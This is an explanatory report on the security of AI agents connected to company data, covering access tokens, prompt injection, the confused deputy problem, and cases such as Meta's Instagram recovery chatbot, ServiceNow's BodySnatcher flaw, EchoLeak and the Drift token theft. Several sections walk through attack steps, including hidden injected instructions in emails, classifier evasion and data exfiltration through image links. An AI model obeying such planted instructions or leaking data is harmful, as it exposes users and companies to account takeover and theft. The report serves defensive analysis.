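# Security of AI agents that access company data: permissions, governance and disclosure

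## How an AI agent comes to hold access to company data

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to achieve a goal. While a plain chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can find the order, issue the refund and email a confirmation if someone has connected it to the order database, the payment system and the mail server. The developer builds and sells the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that connects it to its own systems. The data the agent can then read and change usually belongs to the deployer or its customers.

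*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products of this kind. To qualify, a product had to choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step direction, and be able to write to a computer as well as read from it. Developers released 24 of the 30, or gave them major new agent features, in 2024 and 2025. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which a business assembles agents for its own processes. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues cite this figure but warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

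Companies have long given programs access to data, but no one specifies an agent's actions in advance. The model chooses each action as it runs, based on the text it has just read, some of which comes from people outside the company.

### The agent loop

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic way an agent works. The agent takes in instructions, gathers context from other resources, processes the results, may take some action and returns a response. It can loop several times before it responds, fetching more data or calling more tools each time.

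For example, an online retailer might deploy a support agent that reads emails sent to the company's support address, looks up customer records and can change account details, such as the delivery or email address. A customer might then write that she has moved house.

The customer's message starts the loop. A program called a harness, which surrounds the language model, combines the retailer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the customer's message into a single block of text, the model's context. The model reads the context and outputs the name of the lookup tool, with the customer's email address as the search value. The model has no connection of its own to the customer database, so the harness passes the request to the tool, which presents a credential to the database. The database checks the credential and returns the record. The harness adds the record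 to the context and runs the model again. On the second pass, the model calls the account-change tool with the new address. On the third, it drafts a reply, which the mail tool sends. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no further tool call.

A connector is the software link through which an agent reads or changes data in another system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data sources, so that an agent can discover and use many of them in a consistent way. Booth and colleagues note that MCP relies on existing identity standards to determine who may use these tools and data sources.

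The customer database worked correctly in this exchange. It received a valid request from a program entitled to make it, but had no information about why the model had produced that request or whose words had prompted it.

### Read access and write access

The distinction between read and write permission is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use, in which an intruder prevents legitimate users from reaching their data. Read access exposes a company mainly to the first, and write access adds the other two. They also observed that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, which means that keeping outsiders out is not enough.

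With read access alone, the support agent could disclose a customer's address and order history to the wrong person. With write access, it could add a stranger's email address to her account. The stranger could then request a password reset and lock her out. The retailer can restore an altered record if it notices the change and has kept a copy, but it cannot undo a disclosure.

An agent with "read-only" access to a database can still leak its contents if the agent also has a tool for sending messages. Sending an email doesn't change a customer record, but it can send a copy outside the company. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) foresaw attacks on personal assistants that can read mail, look up personal data and send mail. An attacker could ask such an assistant for the data and receive it without anyone else taking part.

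Even without an attacker, an agent can do damage. Adithyan RK (2026) points out in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, published in the trade publication VentureBeat, that a single reasoning error by the model can delete the wrong record, send a message to the wrong recipient or trigger a payment if the agent has permission to do so.

### Authentication, authorisation and access tokens

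A request for data must pass two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation decides what they may do. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a guarded door. The guard must know which users may enter, and each user must be able to prove their identity reliably, usually through a match between something the guard knows and something the user possesses.

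People have traditionally used passwords to gain access to a system. Software more often uses an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a system within stated limits, called scopes. A token for a retailer's customer database might have a scope for reading records but none for changing them, so the database would refuse any change the agent attempted. A standard called OAuth defines how systems generate, protect and deliver these tokens, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses it as its main method of authorising agents. OpenID Connect, a protocol built on OAuth, handles authentication.

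Many credentials restrict access less precisely than this. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request, and it typically opens everything the service offers. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo object that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, since any person or program with a copy can use it. A bearer token has the same weakness, because the receiving system accepts it from whoever presents it, although it can at least carry scopes. Fisher and Galluzzo add that people often leave both kinds unprotected in configuration files and logs. People use these credentials because a long-lived key is often the quickest way to get a trial version of an agent working, but the key keeps working after the trial ends and after someone steals it.

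### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can hold its authority in three ways, and the choice affects what it can access and what the company can find out afterwards.

Under delegated access, the agent acts on behalf of a particular user. An employee signs in and approves a request for certain scopes, and the agent receives a token that links its actions to her. The agent cannot open a file that she could not open herself, but it may still receive far more access than it needs. A sales manager might have the right to export the whole customer list, use it twice a year, and unthinkingly pass it on to an agent that only needs her calendar. A cruder practice is to give the agent the user's password or run it inside the user's own account on a laptop. NIST warns that the agent can then impersonate the user. The logs show the user's name, and investigators may be unable to establish whether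 the user or the agent made a given change.

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. It suits work done when no employee is signed in, such as handling mail that arrives at night. Its drawback is that anyone who can influence the agent can potentially use the account's authority, even if they would be entitled to little access themselves. RK attributes overly broad service accounts to the same haste that produces overly broad API keys. When several programs share one account, the logs do not show which program took an action.

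The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity, with a separate identifier, credentials and permissions. NIST favours this, and wants that identity firmly linked to the user or system operating the agent. The agent can still act for a particular user through delegation, and a well-made token identifies both so that the receiving system can apply the limits on each. Much was still undecided when Booth and colleagues asked industry for comments in February 2026, including what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should be permanent or expire with the task.

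Engineers at the fictional retailer gave the support agent a token for the support mailbox, with scopes for reading and sending email. For the customer database, they took the shortcut of reusing an older support program's service account, which can read and change every customer's record.

| Step | Access | Credential | Where an outsider's text enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Support mailbox, read | Mailbox token | The whole message, including the sender's name |
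| Look up the customer | Customer database, read | Shared service account | Any field that a customer once filled in, such as delivery notes |
| Change account details | Customer database, write | Same service account | No new text, but the model takes the new values from the message |
| Send the reply | Support mailbox, send | Mailbox token | No new text, but the reply can carry record data to whoever wrote in |

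In this arrangement, the agent authenticates itself to the database, but nobody authenticates the customer, who has no credential. The agent has only a message and a sender's address, which is easy to forge.

### Prompt injection

Anyone who knows the support address can put text into the agent's context. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system himself, as when a chatbot user writes a message meant to override the developer's rules, and indirect when it is in material the agent reads.

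Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and instructions hidden from the user on that page could affect the model. According to the same paper, an attacker can also plant instructions in code that a programmer imports from a public repository, in text that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chat, or in images. Email is particularly useful to an attacker, who can send it to a chosen target without waiting for a search to turn up a malicious page.

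An outsider might write to the retailer posing as a customer who has lost access to her old mailbox. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, he adds that the verification team has approved the request and that the support system should now replace the account's email address. A human clerk would not notice the line, but the harness puts it into the model's context with the rest of the message. If the model then calls the account-change tool, the outsider can take over the account with just a password reset.

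Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written site passes them to the database, which executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the text so far. The retailer's instructions and the outsider's email both reach it as tokens, and no part of its mechanism separates commands from content. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues,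 2024) starts from the same observation that applications join several inputs into one stream and the model cannot distinguish their sources.

A developer can put markers around the email or add a warning that the model must not obey anything inside them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. The markers and warning are also text, so their effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to them. How far training can improve that response is disputed. David C thinks it very possible, based on how current models work, that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection. According to the survey, building a model that reads untrusted text for information without letting it alter goals or permissions is a research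 aim.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recounted a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of its compilers, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. To let it write that file, engineers gave it permission to write to any file in the directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

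Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the output had been correct when it was written. Hardy traced the trouble to the compiler's having authority from two sources, the company and the user who ran it. The compiler could not specify which authority to use for a particular file. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because users sometimes had good reason to write to that directory, and the engineers would have had to revise the list of forbidden names whenever they added a sensitive file. Hardy preferred what he called a capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and confers the right to use it. Users would have to supply a capability for any file they wanted output written to, so a user with no right to the billing file could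 not direct output there.

The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. The retailer gives it the power to change accounts, but the request to change this particular account comes from whoever wrote the email. The attack does not need hidden text. A polite request to change the address on someone else's account would work if the model acted on it, and a filter that looks only for disguised commands would miss it.

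David C considers language models worse than the classical case and calls them "inherently confusable". Engineers can rebuild a compiler so that each write carries the right authority, but a model has to infer whose purpose it is serving from text that an attacker has partly written. That is a strong reason to doubt the model's judgement as the last line of defence. It is a weaker objection to Hardy's remedy, because the account-change tool could refuse any change without proof that the customer had signed in, whatever the model had inferred.

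### Least privilege and the rival remedies

The oldest general answer is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, but also to leave fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. In the same paper they advised designers to start from no access and grant permission case by case. An allowlist, a list of the only systems, data or actions an agent may use, follows that advice. RK concludes that an agent that only needs to read a customer record should not hold a credential that can also write to it. At the retailer this would mean replacing the shared service account with separate tokens for lookup and for changes, and restricting the token for changes to a few fields.

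Agents make the principle harder to apply. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can determine the minimum access for a program whose actions are not fully predictable when the company deploys it. In the invented case, changing accounts is part of the support agent's job, so even the minimum access includes the power that an attacker wants.

The competing remedies intervene at different points. Developers can train the model to resist instructions in an email, which keeps the agent as useful as before and makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. Designers can instead keep untrusted text away from powerful tools. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the support agent from changing any account in response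 to an email, which is part of what the retailer bought it to do. Identity specialists would give each agent its own identity with narrow, short-lived permissions. Others would confine the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files, networks and programs it can reach, or have a person approve consequential actions. NIST warns, however, that people who face too many approval requests begin to click "allow" by reflex.

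In its October 2026 guidance, NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Stopping a confused deputy, an agent tricked into misusing its access, requires a combination of delegation, least privilege and fixed access rules. The decision about what an agent may do must also be separate from the agent's own choice of what to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every one of its principles.

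## How outsiders could gain privileged access through support chatbots

In spring 2026, Instagram users suffered the kind of takeover that threatened the invented retailer's customers. Strangers took control of their accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to help recover them. Some months earlier, a security researcher had found a way for an outsider to direct AI agents with an administrator's rights on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to automate IT and business work. Neither method needed the hidden instructions that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated. Meta and its critics disagree about whether its chatbot was at fault, and the answer affects what a company with a similar assistant should fix first.

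### The Instagram recovery tool

Recovering a locked Instagram account used to be slow. A blog quoted in Krebs on Security (2026) complained that it could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. In December 2025, Meta announced an AI assistant that would make the process "faster and simpler" (Engadget, *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, 2026). In March 2026, the company said it was extending AI support to every Facebook and Instagram account and that the assistant could reset passwords (404 Media, *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*). Meta also says its automated agents raised the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year (Isaac and Tan, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, 2026). That figure predates the March expansion, but it helps explain why Meta wanted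 software to handle account recovery.

The tool is called High Touch Support. Videos that circulated on the messaging service Telegram show a short conversation in which an attacker named the target's account and asked the assistant to link a new email address to it. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address and, once the attacker had repeated the code in the chat, offered a password reset.

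The code made the exchange look like a security check. Normally a one-time code shows that the person asking can open a mailbox already linked to the account. Here it went to a mailbox the stranger had just named, so the correct code showed only that he could read his own mail. Attackers also disguised their location to appear close to the target. Meta had said in December that its systems were getting better at recognising an account holder's usual device and familiar locations, but location is weak evidence of identity and easy to fake.

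In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, the company's lawyer Amber Hannah wrote that a locked-out user can ask High Touch Support to email a password reset link. The system should have refused if the address the user gave did not match the one on the account, but because of a bug it sent the link to that address anyway. The videos show a code rather than a link, but in both versions the means of resetting the password went to someone who had not shown any connection to the account.

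Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, seems to have stopped the attack. Hannah wrote that a stranger with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on this protection. Engadget had earlier reported researchers' claims that the attack worked even on accounts that had it, but according to Krebs, the hackers themselves said their method failed on such accounts. The hackers had no obvious reason to understate their success, so the earlier claims are probably wrong. The second factor helped because it was a separate check that stayed in place after the assistant replaced the password.

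Hackers posted pro-Iranian material on the dormant Obama White House account and the account of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have seized short usernames with a combined resale value of more than $500,000.

### How long it lasted and how many people it affected

The first official figures came from data breach reports that state laws require companies to file. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives 17 April 2026 as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date of discovery, 44 days later. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives 17 April as the possible date of the first unauthorised access. The start date is less certain because Engadget, citing 404 Media, reported that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. Krebs found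 that word of the method began to spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May, the day Meta says it discovered the problem.

According to the Maine entry, the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), from this week in security, gave the figure as "at least" 20,225, but Hannah's letter suggests the true number may be lower. She counted 37 people in Nebraska whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had not enabled two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised party had likely entered. She called that number an upper bound because some of the people who got in may have been the rightful owners. Her statement covered only Nebraska, but the national total should also be an upper bound if Meta counted the same way everywhere, which seems likely.

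On 10 June, Isaac and Tan, who had seen internal Meta documents, reported a larger figure of roughly 34,000 affected accounts. According to the documents, hackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The 34,000 therefore includes more than the breached accounts and does not correct the number in the Maine filing. Retellings blurred this difference, including GigaLaw's digest of the story, *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*.

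Isaac and Tan do not explain what happened to the other 14,000 accounts. Attackers may have obtained a reset but been unable to pass the second login check. That would fit the way Hannah counted, but Meta has not confirmed it. The changed usernames are the clearest sign of hostile takeover. On these figures, between 3,500 and 20,225 people probably lost control of an account to a stranger, and the true number may be close to the top of that range.

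Meta says it does not know what information the intruders viewed. The intruders could have read direct messages, phone numbers, dates of birth and details of linked services, which may have harmed many victims more than losing their usernames.

### Was the chatbot tricked?

Most early reports described the attack on Meta's support chatbot as a deception. Krebs described instructions for tricking the bot, and *this week in security* wrote that hackers had repeatedly tricked it into handing over control of accounts. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that chatbots are as eager to help and as open to persuasion as human support staff. On this view, Meta's chatbot had the same weakness that con artists have long exploited in call-centre employees.

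Meta rejects that description. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," Hannah wrote. She blamed "a separate code path" that failed to compare the two email addresses. Spokesman Andy Stone told *The New York Times* that some back-end checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Meta had a commercial interest in this explanation. It was introducing a chatbot for other businesses that same month, and a bug in ordinary code worries buyers much less than a model that strangers can manipulate. But the explanation is specific, a company lawyer gave it in writing to law enforcement officials, and it matches the repair Meta promised. Nobody outside the company can confirm it without the code or the conversation logs.

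In the videos, the attacker made a short, polite request that a locked-out user might also make. This casts some doubt on the press account, which implies that a model with better judgement would have prevented the takeovers. Simon Willison, a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, commented that the case hardly counted as an example of it (Willison, 2026). He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole recovery process, which allowed an attacker to take over an account in a single conversation.

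Even a better model would have had little information to tell an owner from an impostor. An owner who has lost access to an old mailbox will give a username, a new email address and a plausible location, just as an attacker would. The model could have asked further questions, but a determined attacker can look up a celebrity's birthday or her dog's name. It could have sent doubtful cases to a human, although users who had lost accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach one. A more suspicious model might have stopped some attackers but also turned away some owners, and nobody could have known in advance how many of each.

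If Meta's account is right, the remedy is a deterministic check, one that always gives the same answer to the same input. Ordinary code would compare the address in the request with the address on the account and refuse to send anything if they differ. This would have blocked every takeover of the kind Hannah describes, whatever the attacker had told the model. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool.

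The rule disadvantages people who no longer control the address on file. They are among those most in need of a recovery service, and the blog that Krebs quotes assumed that relinking a lost address was one of the assistant's jobs. If Meta did intend the assistant to do that, matching addresses could not have been the only safeguard, and the assistant should have required some other proof of ownership from these users. Hannah's letter does not mention any other proof.

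The security specialist Bruce Schneier draws a harsher conclusion in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026). He accepts that Meta has probably blocked this tactic but argues that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that language model chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application". He is right that no filter can anticipate everything a person might say to a model. But a check on the address does not need to, because it restricts what the system will do however the request is worded. His objection is much stronger in cases that such a check cannot settle, where an owner has lost access to both her phone and her mailbox and someone has to judge whether her story is true. Attackers will try to deceive the model if Meta leaves that judgement to one.

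The evidence supports Meta's account of the immediate cause. The published descriptions of the videos do not show the assistant breaking a rule it had been given, and a missing check is enough to explain what happened, with no need for persuasion. "Functioned as intended" is still a narrow defence, because Meta intended the assistant to take requests from anyone who claimed to own an account and to start a password reset for them. Whoever connected the assistant to the reset system needed to make sure that the system would refuse strangers, and Meta had said at the March launch that it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems.

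### ServiceNow and the shared secret

In the second case, which involves corporate systems, Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found a flaw and reported it to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later, and the details became public in January 2026. Costello named the flaw "BodySnatcher", and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-12420.

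ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches an employee's message to a fixed workflow, such as filing a support ticket, and can do only what a developer has written into that workflow. Many companies connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that staff can ask for a new laptop without logging in to ServiceNow. ServiceNow later added an application, Now Assist AI Agents, that let outside programs send requests through the same interface to agents built on language models.

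As Costello explains in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, the interface had to verify that each message came from a trusted program and identify the employee behind it. The program authenticated with a fixed secret that ServiceNow had shipped to all its customers, so anyone who learned it could present it to any company where the feature was active. The interface identified the employee by email address alone, without a password or second factor, and treated the rest of the conversation as coming from that employee. Even if a customer required two-factor authentication for every login, these requests never passed through the login page.

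Costello judged that these two errors carried little risk on their own. An impostor could message the human support desk in an administrator's name and hope that someone acted on it, but the replies would go to an address the impostor didn't control.

The serious danger came from an AI agent that ServiceNow supplied as an example with the new application. This agent could create records in any table of a customer's system, including the tables that list users and their roles. Costello found that an agent only had to be switched on to run outside testing, although the common understanding was that someone also had to deploy it to a chat channel. In his demonstration, he posed as an administrator, had the agent create a new account with full administrative rights, and logged in to that account. An intruder with such an account could have reached almost everything the company kept on the platform,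 which might include health records or social security numbers.

As a safeguard on the tool that created records, ServiceNow had the agent ask the user to confirm each change before making it. But the agent asked in the same unverified conversation that the request came from, so the impostor could approve his own instructions, even without seeing the question.

In its description for MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the vulnerability's entry in the public catalogue, ServiceNow confirmed that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and credited Costello with the discovery. The entry does not mention the shared secret or the matching by email address, so those details rest on AppOmni's account. Costello's claim that this is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability anyone has found deserves some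 caution, because he gives no ranking to support it and AppOmni sells a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents, which he recommends at the end of his article.

There is no known case of an attacker using the flaw. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, entered "Exploitation: none" in the record on 14 January 2026, two days after publication. GCVE's later copy of the record, *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), still shows the January assessment and does not reflect a new search. An attack might also have been hard to spot, because the platform would have processed the intruder's requests under the administrator's identity. In October 2025, ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts, but customers who run the software themselves had to install the update, and any who did not may still be exposed.

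### AI failures or ordinary authorisation failures

Both systems asked for some proof before allowing a powerful action, but that proof did not establish the requester's identity.

| | Instagram recovery tool | ServiceNow agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proof the system accepted | A code or link sent to an address the requester supplied | A secret common to all customers, and an employee's email address |
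| What it established | The requester could read that mailbox | The requester knew the secret and the address |
| Action it opened | Resetting the password of someone else's account | Anything the impersonated employee could do, including creating administrators |
| Known harm | Up to 20,225 people, by Meta's count | None on record |

Both mistakes are much older than language models. Programmers were already shipping products with a single built-in password, and support desks were already resetting passwords for impostors. ServiceNow classified its flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a standard category that applies to any kind of software. This history and classification are the best argument for calling both cases ordinary authorisation failures. A company that responded by buying a better model would therefore be spending money on the wrong problem.

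One way to test the argument is to imagine each system with a fixed menu instead of a language model. Instagram's menu might have an option to send a reset link to an address that the user types in. With the same bug behind it, strangers would have taken over the same accounts, so if Meta is right about the cause, the attack did not require AI. But at ServiceNow, an impostor posing as an administrator could only have chosen among workflows that a developer had written in advance, and few developers would write one that lets a chat user create administrators. The agent could turn any plain-language request into changes to any table. This flexibility made a modest flaw critical, which supports Costello's more general claim that AI agents amplify traditional security flaws.

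Replacing the model with a flawless one would not have fixed either system. At ServiceNow, the platform identified the user to the agent as an administrator, and administrators do create accounts and assign roles. A perfect model might have found the request unusual, but it would have had no sound basis for refusing. On Instagram, it would have faced an apparent owner with a common problem. In both systems, the error was in what the surrounding software accepted as proof, and the model had no independent way to detect it.

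AI therefore contributed to these failures mainly through the powers people gave it. Meta let a public chatbot reset passwords, and ServiceNow let an example agent write anywhere. Tymshare's engineers had made the same mistake with Hardy's compiler. Costello argues that requiring a second factor when the interface linked a person to an employee's account would have stopped the attack at the impersonation step. Narrower permissions for the agent would have limited the damage even if the impersonation had succeeded.

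The repairs were specific to each product. According to Costello, ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent, but its customers can still build equally powerful agents. He advises them to review each agent before deploying it and to switch off any that nobody needs. Isaac and Tan report that, according to internal documents, Meta decided to pause one experiment with password recovery by chat and leave every other product running. In early June the company introduced its "business agent", which other firms can use to take bookings and complete transactions with their own customers. Those firms will have to decide what a customer must prove before the agent acts.

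## Leaks through documents, stolen tokens and agents' own mistakes

At Instagram and ServiceNow, an outsider could get in by talking to the agent. A company that doesn't let outsiders talk to its agents can still lose data through them. An agent may read a malicious email while working for an employee, a thief may steal the agent's credentials and use them directly, or the agent may delete or publish data with no attacker involved. In 2025, each of these happened or researchers showed that it could, and similar cases followed in 2026.

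### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they are entitled to read. It puts the passages that seem relevant into the model's context with the question, and one of those passages may come from an email that a stranger sent to the employee. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack that exploited this and reported it privately to Microsoft. They named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

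*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The attacker has no login at the target company and cannot query Copilot. He can only send an email. Copilot cannot send email by itself, so he also needs another way to get the data out.

The email first has to pass a classifier, a separate model that Microsoft uses to scan incoming text for injected instructions. The classifier would probably catch a blunt order to ignore all previous instructions, so the attacker writes what looks like an ordinary business request to the human recipient. The email asks for confidential project files and adds that "for compliance" the answer should not mention this email.

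The attack takes effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the message, and she doesn't have to open the email herself. The attacker's text then enters the model's context alongside her company's documents, and the model writes an answer containing a web address with confidential details in it. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them and missed a notation that puts the address at the end of the text, like a footnote.

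The employee would still have to click the link. The attacker avoids that by having the model present the address as the location of an image. The program that displays the answer immediately tries to load the image, and its request includes the whole address, with the stolen details in it.

Microsoft also restricted Copilot's answers to loading images from an allowlist of sites. The attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web pages on request was. An image address pointing to the Teams service made it contact the attacker's server and hand over the data. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

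The attacker could use Copilot to read anything the employee could open. Copilot had only read access, but the surrounding software made automatic web requests that could carry the data out.

No customer is known to have suffered harm. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, finished them on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. It said that nobody had exploited the flaw outside research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" from a production system. They are describing Aim's test, and they add that the private report prevented harm. Microsoft's statement is the only basis for believing that no criminal found the flaw first, and victims would have been unlikely to notice an attack.

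Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Stripping links and images blocks one way for data to leak out. Only excluding outside messages addresses what made the attack possible, which was mixing strangers' text with confidential files, but it makes Copilot less useful to someone who wants a summary of her inbox.

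### Further Copilot leaks in 2026

Researchers soon found other ways to extract data. In June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), an attack that required the victim to click one link. The link opened Copilot's own search page, and its address contained text that Copilot treated as an instruction. Copilot then searched the victim's data and put the results into an outgoing request. The attack could expose emails, meeting details, files and one-time login codes. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the attack as a research demonstration with no reports of exploitation.

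The researchers who discovered EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. They had used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails. The first attack again hid data in an image address, which Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address carrying data, which Microsoft's background systems opened while processing the file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that this could happen even after the conversation had ended. The third used the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. According to Microsoft's documentation, this sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers sent data out of it directly.

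The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft finished patching them on 15 November. Cato knows of no affected customers. An email could still make Copilot leak data more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, which suggests that the fix blocked the known ways of getting data out but left the underlying weakness in place. In Microsoft's defence, skilled researchers found every one of these flaws before any known criminal did. That may change, because *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for this kind of attack.

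### Salesloft Drift: one vendor's tokens

A thief with a stolen access token can get into a company's systems without manipulating a model. Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, the platform where they kept their sales and support records, and some connected it to their email. Each connection depended on an OAuth token that let Drift into the customer's system.

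From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, intruders used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the campaign in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, written for Google's threat-intelligence group, which tracks the intruders as UNC6395. The intruders counted the records in several tables and then copied information about client accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then searched the copied data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google judged that they mainly aimed to collect such credentials.

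Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost data may be lower.

One integration endangered hundreds of companies because they had all given the same vendor, Salesloft, access to their Salesforce accounts. The stolen tokens let the attackers in without having to defeat each company's defences separately. Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce received requests with valid credentials from an application its customers had approved. Two-factor authentication would not have stopped these requests, because a token stands in for a login that has already taken place.

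The danger extended beyond Salesforce. On 28 August, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the platform as potentially compromised, although Salesloft had initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google had confirmed that the intruders used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to enter a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. Any password or cloud key in the stolen records could also open systems that had never been connected to Drift.

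The limits on the tokens did help in one respect. The Drift Email tokens gave access only to mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the intruders could not use them to read a company's other mail.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace pending an investigation. Google later revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the connection to Workspace. Larsen and colleagues urged customers to replace every credential connected to Drift or found in the exposed records, and to shorten Salesforce session lifetimes. The intruders had deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained, so companies could still investigate what data the intruders took. Google's report does not explain how the intruders first obtained the tokens, which makes it hard to know what would have prevented the original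 theft.

Drift's language model played no known part in the theft, although the headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* mentions a "third-party AI agent". An ordinary scheduling program with the same tokens would have created the same exposure. In June 2026, intruders used OAuth tokens to reach customers of Klue, a business intelligence platform, through its Salesforce integration. Poireault (2026) reports in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed the breach had affected them. These firms sell security products, but they had relied on a supplier to protect their tokens.

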